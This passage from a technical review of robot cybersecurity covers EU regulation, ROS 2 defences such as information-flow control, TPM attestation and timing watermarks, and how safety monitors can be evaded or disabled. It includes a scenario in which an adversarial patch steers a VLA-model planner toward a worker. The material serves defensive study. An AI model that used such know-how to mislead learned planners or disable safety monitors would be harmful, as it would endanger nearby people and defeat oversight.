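The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that connect to a device or network, wherever the manufacturer is based. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must now warn the authorities within 24 hours, give more details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. A researcher's demonstration on his own robots does not trigger this reporting duty, so the duty would not have covered Laflamme's findings even if he had published them a month later.

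The Act's main duties, which apply from December 2027, will matter more for robots like the G1. Products will have to be sold without known exploitable flaws, with secure default settings and with protection against unauthorised access. Manufacturers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years. They are responsible for the components they build in, so a manufacturer that ships an unsupported ROS 2 release will have to deal with its flaws. The Act does not require SROS2 or any other particular tool. Robots already on the market by December 2027 are exempt from the design rules unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duties still cover them.

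The Machinery Regulation links safety and security most directly. It replaces a 2006 directive and requires that connecting another device to a machine not create a hazard. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software against accidental and deliberate corruption, and the machine must record interventions in that software. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. A manufacturer would find it hard to justify a humanoid under this rule if anyone within Bluetooth range could turn off its collision detection.

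The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether this requirement covers a detector such as SAFE, whose network stops changing after training.

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition added cybersecurity requirements, but only for attacks that could affect safety, so it may not cover the theft of camera images. The standard does not apply to consumer robots or to a G1 in a university lobby, which is not an industrial robot.

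IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, covers security more broadly. It defines four security levels according to the threat a system should resist, from accidental misuse at level 1 to a well-funded specialist at level 4. It also recommends dividing a plant into zones and controlling the connections between them, which would put a robot on its own network. A buyer can write a required level into a purchase contract without waiting for the new laws.

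Companies may still struggle to decide who is responsible for robot security. TecnoAndroid's *Unitree, l'exploit UniPwn mostra i danni fisici dei robot violati* notes that each European law covers part of the risk from robots, and that companies similarly divide the work among IT, legal compliance, workplace safety and production. A missing firmware update on a G1 could concern all four departments, so a company needs to make one of them responsible for installing it.

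## Trials that combine defences across layers, and what hinders them

A signature on a ROS 2 message proves which program sent it, but not that its contents are true. If a hijacked LiDAR driver reports 10 metres instead of 2, SROS2 signs the false distance like any other. In tests on a Franka robot arm, *Seeing is Not Believing* found that data falsified before it was signed was accepted as authentic, and that four statistical checks each missed at least 87% of cases.

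Sabouri describes the general problem that authentication at one layer of a robot does not automatically extend to the next. Combining defences might cover some of these gaps. ROSRV combined message rules with access control in 2014, and newer systems control where data travels, check which software a robot is running, or look for changes in the timing of its messages.

### Controlling where data travels

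SROS2 permissions apply to one topic at a time. A program with permission to read the camera images can republish them on another topic, and the camera driver has no control over who reads them there. Information-flow control instead gives data a label that stays with it from program to program. Pandya, Kumar and colleagues built such a system, Picaros, described in *Decentralized Information-Flow Control for ROS2* (2024).

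A label is a set of tags. When the warehouse robot's camera driver publishes a picture, Picaros adds a tag such as camera:image. Programs have labels too, and Picaros enforces two rules, in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

- *L*(data) ⊆ *L*(reader). A program can read a picture only if its own label includes every tag on the picture. If a tag is missing, the program has to request it from the camera driver, which can refuse.
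- *L*(publisher) ⊆ *L*(data). Everything a program publishes carries all the tags in that program's label. A planner that has read the pictures cannot pass them on without the camera's tag, even under a new topic name.

Suppose the owner installs a logging program that uploads pictures to an outside firm. The camera driver can deny the logging program the tag and authorise another program to blur people's faces and publish the result without the tag. The logging program can then read only the blurred pictures.

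Picaros enforces these rules with attribute-based encryption. To read a message, a program needs a key for every tag on it, and only the program that created a tag can issue keys for it. Each key works only for the program that requested it, so two programs cannot combine their keys to read a message that neither may read alone. No central server needs to track the labels, which suits ROS 2 because its programs find each other directly.

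Pandya and colleagues compared Picaros with SROS2 on three groups of connected programs from iRobot's benchmark suite. The table gives the average time a message took to travel the shortest path between two chosen programs.

| Benchmark | Programs that add a tag | SROS2 | Picaros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 1 | 0.85 ms | 10.4 ms |
| Sierra Nevada | 1 | 0.94 ms | 13.6 ms |
| Mont Blanc | 1 | 1.34 ms | 61.3 ms |
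| Mont Blanc | 4 | 1.34 ms | 115.0 ms |
| Mont Blanc | 7 | 1.34 ms | 316.9 ms |

Memory use also rose by 13–62% and power draw by 4.5–11%. During the extra delay, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel about 1.4 centimetres in the Cedar test and 47 centimetres in the slowest Mont Blanc test.

The delay grows with the number of tags because every program along the path has to decrypt and re-encrypt the message for each one. If all but the last program in a chain of *N* add a tag, this takes *N*(*N* − 1) operations, or 20 for five programs and 90 for ten. If only the first program adds a tag, the totals are 8 and 18.

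Tags can also accumulate where they serve little purpose. The warehouse robot's planner reads pictures and LiDAR scans, so its velocity commands would carry both tags, and the motor controller would need keys from both drivers to turn the wheels. The owner could let the planner remove the tags, but would then have to trust it not to leak pictures.

Picaros protects only secrecy. Information-flow systems can also have integrity labels, which record how far the sources of data can be trusted, but Pandya and colleagues left these out. With integrity labels, the motor controller could reject commands that depended on a program from an unknown supplier. They would not expose an adversarial patch, however, because the misleading picture would come from an intact, trusted camera.

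Picaros also relies on the operating system's kernel and on the ROS 2 libraries inside each program, so an intruder with root access could probably bypass it. Pandya and colleagues assume that the robot's hardware checks the kernel for tampering at start-up.

### Checking software before it joins the network

DDS Security+, by Wagner and colleagues, adds a software check to the DDS handshake. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip common in laptops and servers but only recently prominent in embedded devices.

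As a computer starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software it loads and passes it to the chip, which updates a stored value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of software)

Software can add to this chain but cannot remove an earlier entry, so malware that the computer has already recorded cannot erase the evidence.

Suppose the planner and the motor controller run on separate computers. When they connect, the motor controller sends the planner a random number. The chip in the planner's computer signs a report that covers this number, the stored values and the keys for the new connection. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old report, and the keys prevent the attacker from passing off a report from another, clean computer. The motor controller then compares the stored values with the approved ones in the planner's signed permissions file. If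 they differ, it rejects the connection.

Wagner and colleagues checked the handshake with Tamarin, the program that Lauser and colleagues used on DDS Security. They also built it into Fast DDS and measured connection times on a laptop with a TPM:

| Security setting | One connection | Eight connections at once |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates only | 340 ms | 520 ms |
| One side attests | 520 ms | 1,800 ms |
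| Both sides attest | 710 ms | 3,200 ms |

By these figures, the chip needs roughly 170 milliseconds per report and can produce only one at a time. If the warehouse robot's four programs ran as separate processes on one computer, mutual attestation between all six pairs would take twelve reports, or about two seconds at start-up. Messages travel as fast as before once the programs are connected, so most robots could probably tolerate this delay. It would affect a robot that had to reconnect while moving more, and an attacker might be able to keep the chip busy with repeated requests. Wagner and colleagues leave protection against such overload, and integration with ROS 2, for later work.

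The check happens only when two participants connect, so existing connections stay open if malware takes over the planner later. Listing approved values is also optional, so that computers without a TPM can still join. If an owner forgets to list them for the planner, its software goes unchecked, much as SROS2's permissive mode lets a program start without security.

Updates are a further problem, because new software produces new values and someone has to sign new permissions files. Deng and colleagues showed that SROS2 accepted outdated permissions files. If DDS Security+ did the same, a robot running old, vulnerable software could present the outdated file that approved that software.

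Eckel (2025) points out in *Enhancing Transparency and Trust in Remote Attestation* that traditional attestation overlooks components such as software containers and interpreters. This matters for ROS 2 robots, whose programs often run in Docker containers or are written in Python. A chip may confirm that the Python interpreter is genuine without recording which script it runs. The owner would also have to ensure that the measurements cover a learned planner's weights, since an attacker can change the robot's behaviour by replacing the weights alone.

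### Combining attestation with packet timing

In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets*, Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues (2026) combined attestation with several kinds of network monitoring. The experiments they describe used one TurtleBot3 rather than a fleet. The robot received velocity commands over Wi-Fi 50 times a second, and they left its ROS 2 traffic unencrypted.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) checked the robot's identity and software before it joined the network, which added 314 milliseconds to start-up. A separate small computer collected logs from the robot, and another monitored Wi-Fi for suspicious management messages. The team also built a timing watermark, a hidden pattern in the gaps between commands, to reveal whether somebody had intercepted and altered the commands.

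The controller lengthens or shortens each gap by a random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The robot then calculates the kurtosis of the last 250 gaps:

*K* = average of (gap − mean gap)⁴ / [average of (gap − mean gap)²]²

Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. A relay that holds each command while changing it disturbs the gaps between commands, so the robot raises an alarm if their kurtosis, *K*, falls below 2.0 or rises above 4.5.

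Gonzales and colleagues tried four attacks:

| What failed | Measured or observed effect | What detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi connection | The robot left its elliptical path | Wi-Fi monitor |
| Network capacity | Packet loss rose from at most 0.08% to as much as 1.6%, and the robot turned late and too widely | Limit on traffic volume |
| Capacity to accept connections | Variation in packet delay rose from under 1 ms to about 6 ms, and the robot kept stopping | Limit on connection requests |
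| Integrity of commands | False speeds reached the robot, with almost no change in delay or loss | Timing watermark and a check of network addresses |

The watermark detected all 20 attacks on the commands and raised one false alarm in 20 clean runs. The address check detected the attack in all ten tests. Ordinary network statistics would have missed that attack, so the result is useful evidence for monitoring several signals. However, the watermark's 20 detections in 20 attacks are also compatible with a true detection rate of about 86%.

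The watermark adds random amounts, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, to the gaps between commands. At 50 commands a second, the normal gap is only 20 milliseconds, so about 16% of the gaps would become negative, which is impossible. Gonzales and colleagues do not explain how the controller handles these cases. The random delays are also far larger than the roughly 0.155 milliseconds that encryption added per update in Brodie and colleagues' tests.

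Encryption would also have stopped this attack before the robot moved, because the altered commands would have failed the authentication tag check. The watermark takes up to five seconds to collect 250 gaps, and a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can travel 7.5 metres in that time. The watermark is therefore most useful as a backup, or for robots whose owners cannot turn encryption on. It would not detect an attacker who hijacked the controller itself, because the false commands would carry the correct watermark.

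None of the four attacks tested whether attestation kept out a computer with altered software. The alerts appeared on an operator's dashboard, and the paper describes no automatic response by the robot. The trial shows that several defences can run together on a small robot, but did not test whether a warning from one could make another more effective.

### Signed sensor readings

*Seeing is Not Believing* proposes moving the signature from the sensor's driver to the sensor. A secure microcontroller, or a protected area of a processor, would sign each reading together with a counter that only goes up. Software between the sensor and the planner then couldn't invent a reading or pass off an old one as new.

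Suppose the warehouse robot's LiDAR signs "person at 3.5 metres, number 1041" and then "person at 1.8 metres, number 1042". If a hijacked driver changes 1.8 metres to 10, the signature no longer matches. If the driver resends message 1041 after 1042, the planner rejects it because the counter has gone backwards.

The driver could still hold back reading number 1042 and deliver it late. The counter shows the order of the readings but not their age, so the sensor should also sign the time. If the driver resizes or compresses a picture before passing it on, the original signature no longer matches, so either the sensor has to do this processing itself or the program that does it has to run in a protected area too.

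Speed also limits the choice of chip. A TPM like the one in Wagner and colleagues' laptop takes 170 milliseconds per signed report, so it could handle about six pictures a second, while many cameras take 30. A secure microcontroller might be fast enough, but *Seeing is Not Believing* did not build or test one. Signed readings would not help against LiDAR spoofing or adversarial patches, because the sensor would sign whatever it measured.

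### A patch that steers the robot towards a person

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second when a printed patch comes into view. The planner, a VLA model, turns towards a worker who is standing 3 metres away. The robot has SROS2, a check for adversarial patches, a failure detector like SAFE, and the monitor that limits the speed to 0.5 metres per second within 2 metres of a person. After half a second, with the worker 2.25 metres away, the situation might look like this:

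| Part of the robot | What it registers | What it does on its own | What other parts could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch check | A suspicious region in the picture | Covers the region, perhaps too late | A warning that the pictures are unreliable |
| LiDAR driver | A person 2.25 m ahead | Publishes the distance | The distance, which the patch cannot change |
| Failure detector | A rising score, still below the threshold | Nothing | The score itself |
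| SROS2 | A valid sender with the right permissions | Delivers the command | The sender's identity and attestation result |
| Speed monitor | 1.5 m/s, with nobody within 2 m | Lets the command through | The speed limit now in force |
| Motor controller | An authentic command | Turns the wheels | The robot's actual speed |

The speed monitor intervenes when the robot is 2 metres from the worker. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, the robot has slowed to 0.5 metres per second by the time it is 1.2 metres away. The speed rule allows this speed, so the monitor does not stop the robot, and it reaches the worker 2.4 seconds later.

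Connecting the patch check to the speed monitor could have prevented this. The monitor might have a rule to stop the robot if the pictures are unreliable and the LiDAR detects a person within 3 metres. If the warning arrived after half a second, the robot would travel another 0.86 metres before stopping about 1.4 metres from the worker.

Creating a ROS 2 topic for such a warning is easy, but there is no agreement on how certain the patch check must be, how long a warning lasts, or which programs may issue or cancel it. The check would also have to be fast, and a full search by RECLAIM takes 5.9 seconds, which is far too long for this incident.

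A simpler rule would also have worked. If the monitor stopped the robot whenever a person was within 1 metre, the robot would halt about 0.84 metres from the worker, even without a warning about the pictures. But that rule would prevent the robot from handing anyone a crate. Shared warnings are most useful for robots that have to work close to people, because they allow strict limits when something is wrong and looser ones the rest of the time.

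### Delay and wireless links

Each extra check between sensing and movement adds delay, and some robots can tolerate very little. Sabouri's survey puts the delay that control loops can tolerate at less than 1 millisecond for industrial arms, 10 for four-legged robots, 100 for drones and 500 for wheeled robots. These categories are rough, so a particular machine may tolerate more or less.

On that scale, a four-legged robot could use either the private broadcast encryption of Deng and colleagues, which adds about 4 milliseconds per message, or Picaros, if it added about 9.6 milliseconds as in the Cedar benchmark. Using both would exceed 10 milliseconds. The measurements come from different computers, so the sum is only a rough guide, but it shows that defences that are fast enough individually can be too slow together. Checks that take seconds, such as RoboGuard's, have to finish before the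 robot moves or run in parallel with its control loop.

Wireless links make the delay harder to predict, and Lee and colleagues explain that changes in bandwidth and latency weaken the timing guarantees a control loop needs. ROS 2's middleware has a priority setting for messages, but it is only a hint, so an alarm may still wait behind a large camera image. An alarm that has to stop the wheels therefore needs a separate wire or another reserved connection.

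### Incompatible alarms

The defences covered so far produce different kinds of output, which a program could not compare directly. SAFE calculates a score with a threshold that changes over time, ROSMonitoring's oracle returns a verdict, RoboGuard accepts or rejects a plan, and the timing watermark gives a value of *K*.

The DDS Security plug-ins for logging and data tagging might help, but ROS 2 does not include them. ROS 2 has a standard diagnostics message, with levels for normal operation, warnings, errors and outdated information. This message is suitable for reporting a broken camera, but it has no agreed field for whether a working camera's images can be trusted.

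Monitors could convert their scores to a common scale using clean runs, as conformal prediction does. If *N* clean runs are available and *m* of them had a score at least as high as the current one, the monitor would report

*p* = (*m* + 1)/(*N* + 1)

If none of 19 clean runs scored as high, *p* is 1/20, or 5%. Whether it came from a failure detector or a network monitor, a small *p* would mean that such a score is rare in normal operation. It would not give the probability of an attack. Each monitor would also still need clean runs from the robot's actual surroundings.

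### Monitors on the same computer

Running every monitor on the robot's main computer is cheap and makes sharing data easy, but an intruder with root access can then turn off all the monitors or falsify their reports. Nesti and colleagues reduced this risk by isolating the learned controller and the fallback in separate virtual machines.

Gonzales and colleagues went further by analysing the logs on a separate computer. When an attack cut the robot's Wi-Fi connection, they could not collect the usual network measurements, but the separate Wi-Fi monitor still raised an alarm. Much of the other data came from small programs on the robot. An intruder with root access could make those programs report that everything was normal, so a separate computer needs to take at least some measurements itself.

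### Separate teams

Feng and colleagues argue that the industry focuses on accurate algorithms and low costs, and often adds security as an afterthought. They also warn that assessing cybersecurity and functional safety separately can miss risks that arise between software, sensors and actuators. Their view comes from a literature review, and they did not survey companies, so it is hard to tell how common the separation is.

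Safety and security teams can also disagree about when to update software. A safety engineer may want to freeze software after testing it, because any change could introduce a dangerous fault, while a security engineer wants to install a patch the same day. Attestation makes this conflict more visible, since every patch changes the approved values. If the teams do not coordinate, a robot may fail to start after an update, or somebody may remove the check to get it working again. European law will soon require manufacturers to treat some attacks as safety hazards, which may lead the teams to work more closely together.

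Research is similarly divided. According to Lee and colleagues, only about 3.5% of ROS 2 studies explicitly examine the middleware, and those studies are typically done in isolation.

### False alarms that add up

Suppose a robot has five independent monitors, and each raises a false alarm in 5% of successful runs. If any alarm stops the robot, the share of successful runs with a needless stop is

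1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The owner could require two alarms before the robot stops. That would reduce needless stops to about 2.3%, but it would miss more attacks, because most attacks affect only some of the monitors. For example, only the patch check and the failure detector might be able to detect a patch. If each independently catches 80% of patches, at least one raises an alarm in 96% of patch attacks, but both do so in only 64%.

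A graded response can reduce this conflict. One alarm could slow the robot down, and a second could stop it. False alarms would then be less disruptive, although a robot that slowed down in almost a quarter of its runs would still annoy its owner.

The monitors' errors may not be independent either. Bad Wi-Fi reception can change delay, packet loss and signal strength together, triggering several alarms without an attacker. Gonzales and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds cause many false alarms for this reason, but their own system used them. Its watermark raised a false alarm in one of 20 clean runs. If that 5% applied to every five-second window, an operator would get 36 false alarms an hour. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably. A monitor that runs continuously needs a much longer test, because even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms.

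### Tests that cover one layer

None of the three combined systems was tested against attacks through both the network and the robot's perception. Pandya and colleagues measured performance and worked through an example with a camera, while Wagner and colleagues analysed a protocol and timed connections. Gonzales and colleagues attacked only the network. Their "multi-layer" attacks targeted different layers of network communication and did not include adversarial patches, LiDAR spoofing or jailbreaks.

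Feng and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the robot's actions change what it senses next and attacks can spread between layers. They suggest measuring recovery by injecting faults and recording how often the fallback succeeds and how long it takes. They also suggest measuring how quickly hardware safety interlocks respond. For the patch incident, such a benchmark would record how far from the worker the robot stopped, whereas most patch studies record only whether the robot completed its task.

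Testing defences in combination takes much longer with each defence added. Five defences that can each be on or off give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testing every combination against five types of attacker, with 30 runs per pairing, would take 4,800 runs. At two minutes per run, that is 160 hours with a physical robot, not counting repairs after collisions. Researchers could do most of the runs in simulation and repeat the most important ones on hardware, but the simulator would have to model the network, the sensors and the physical robot together.

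### When more connections make a robot less safe

Engineers have good reasons to keep defences separate. Connecting them requires additional software that can fail, and attackers might forge the warnings that the defences share. An attacker who hijacks a program that can publish the warning "the pictures are unreliable" can stop the robot at any time.

Connected defences can also reduce a robot's availability. If five components must all work before the robot may move, and each works 99.9% of the time independently of the others, the robot is available 0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5% of the time. Its expected downtime rises from about 1.4 minutes a day with one component to about 7 minutes with five.

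The extra configuration can introduce mistakes. Zanatta, Caiazza and colleagues point out in *Automating ROS2 Security Policies Extraction through Static Analysis* that developers still write SROS2's permissions by hand. Each new monitor adds topics and permissions for them to configure. SROS2 drafts a policy from a recording, which could easily miss an alarm that occurs once a year. SROS2 might then block that alarm when it is needed.

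This objection is strongest against designs in which every defence has to approve every command. It has less force if shared warnings can slow or stop the robot but never loosen a limit. If the patch check crashed, the speed monitor would still apply its ordinary rules to the LiDAR's distances, and the robot would be no less protected than it would be without the check. The speed monitor should also run without the network and have its own connection to the motors.

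Even with this restriction, a false warning could stop the robot at a bad moment. On a drone or a walking robot, the connection would therefore need a fallback controller that can land or balance the machine.
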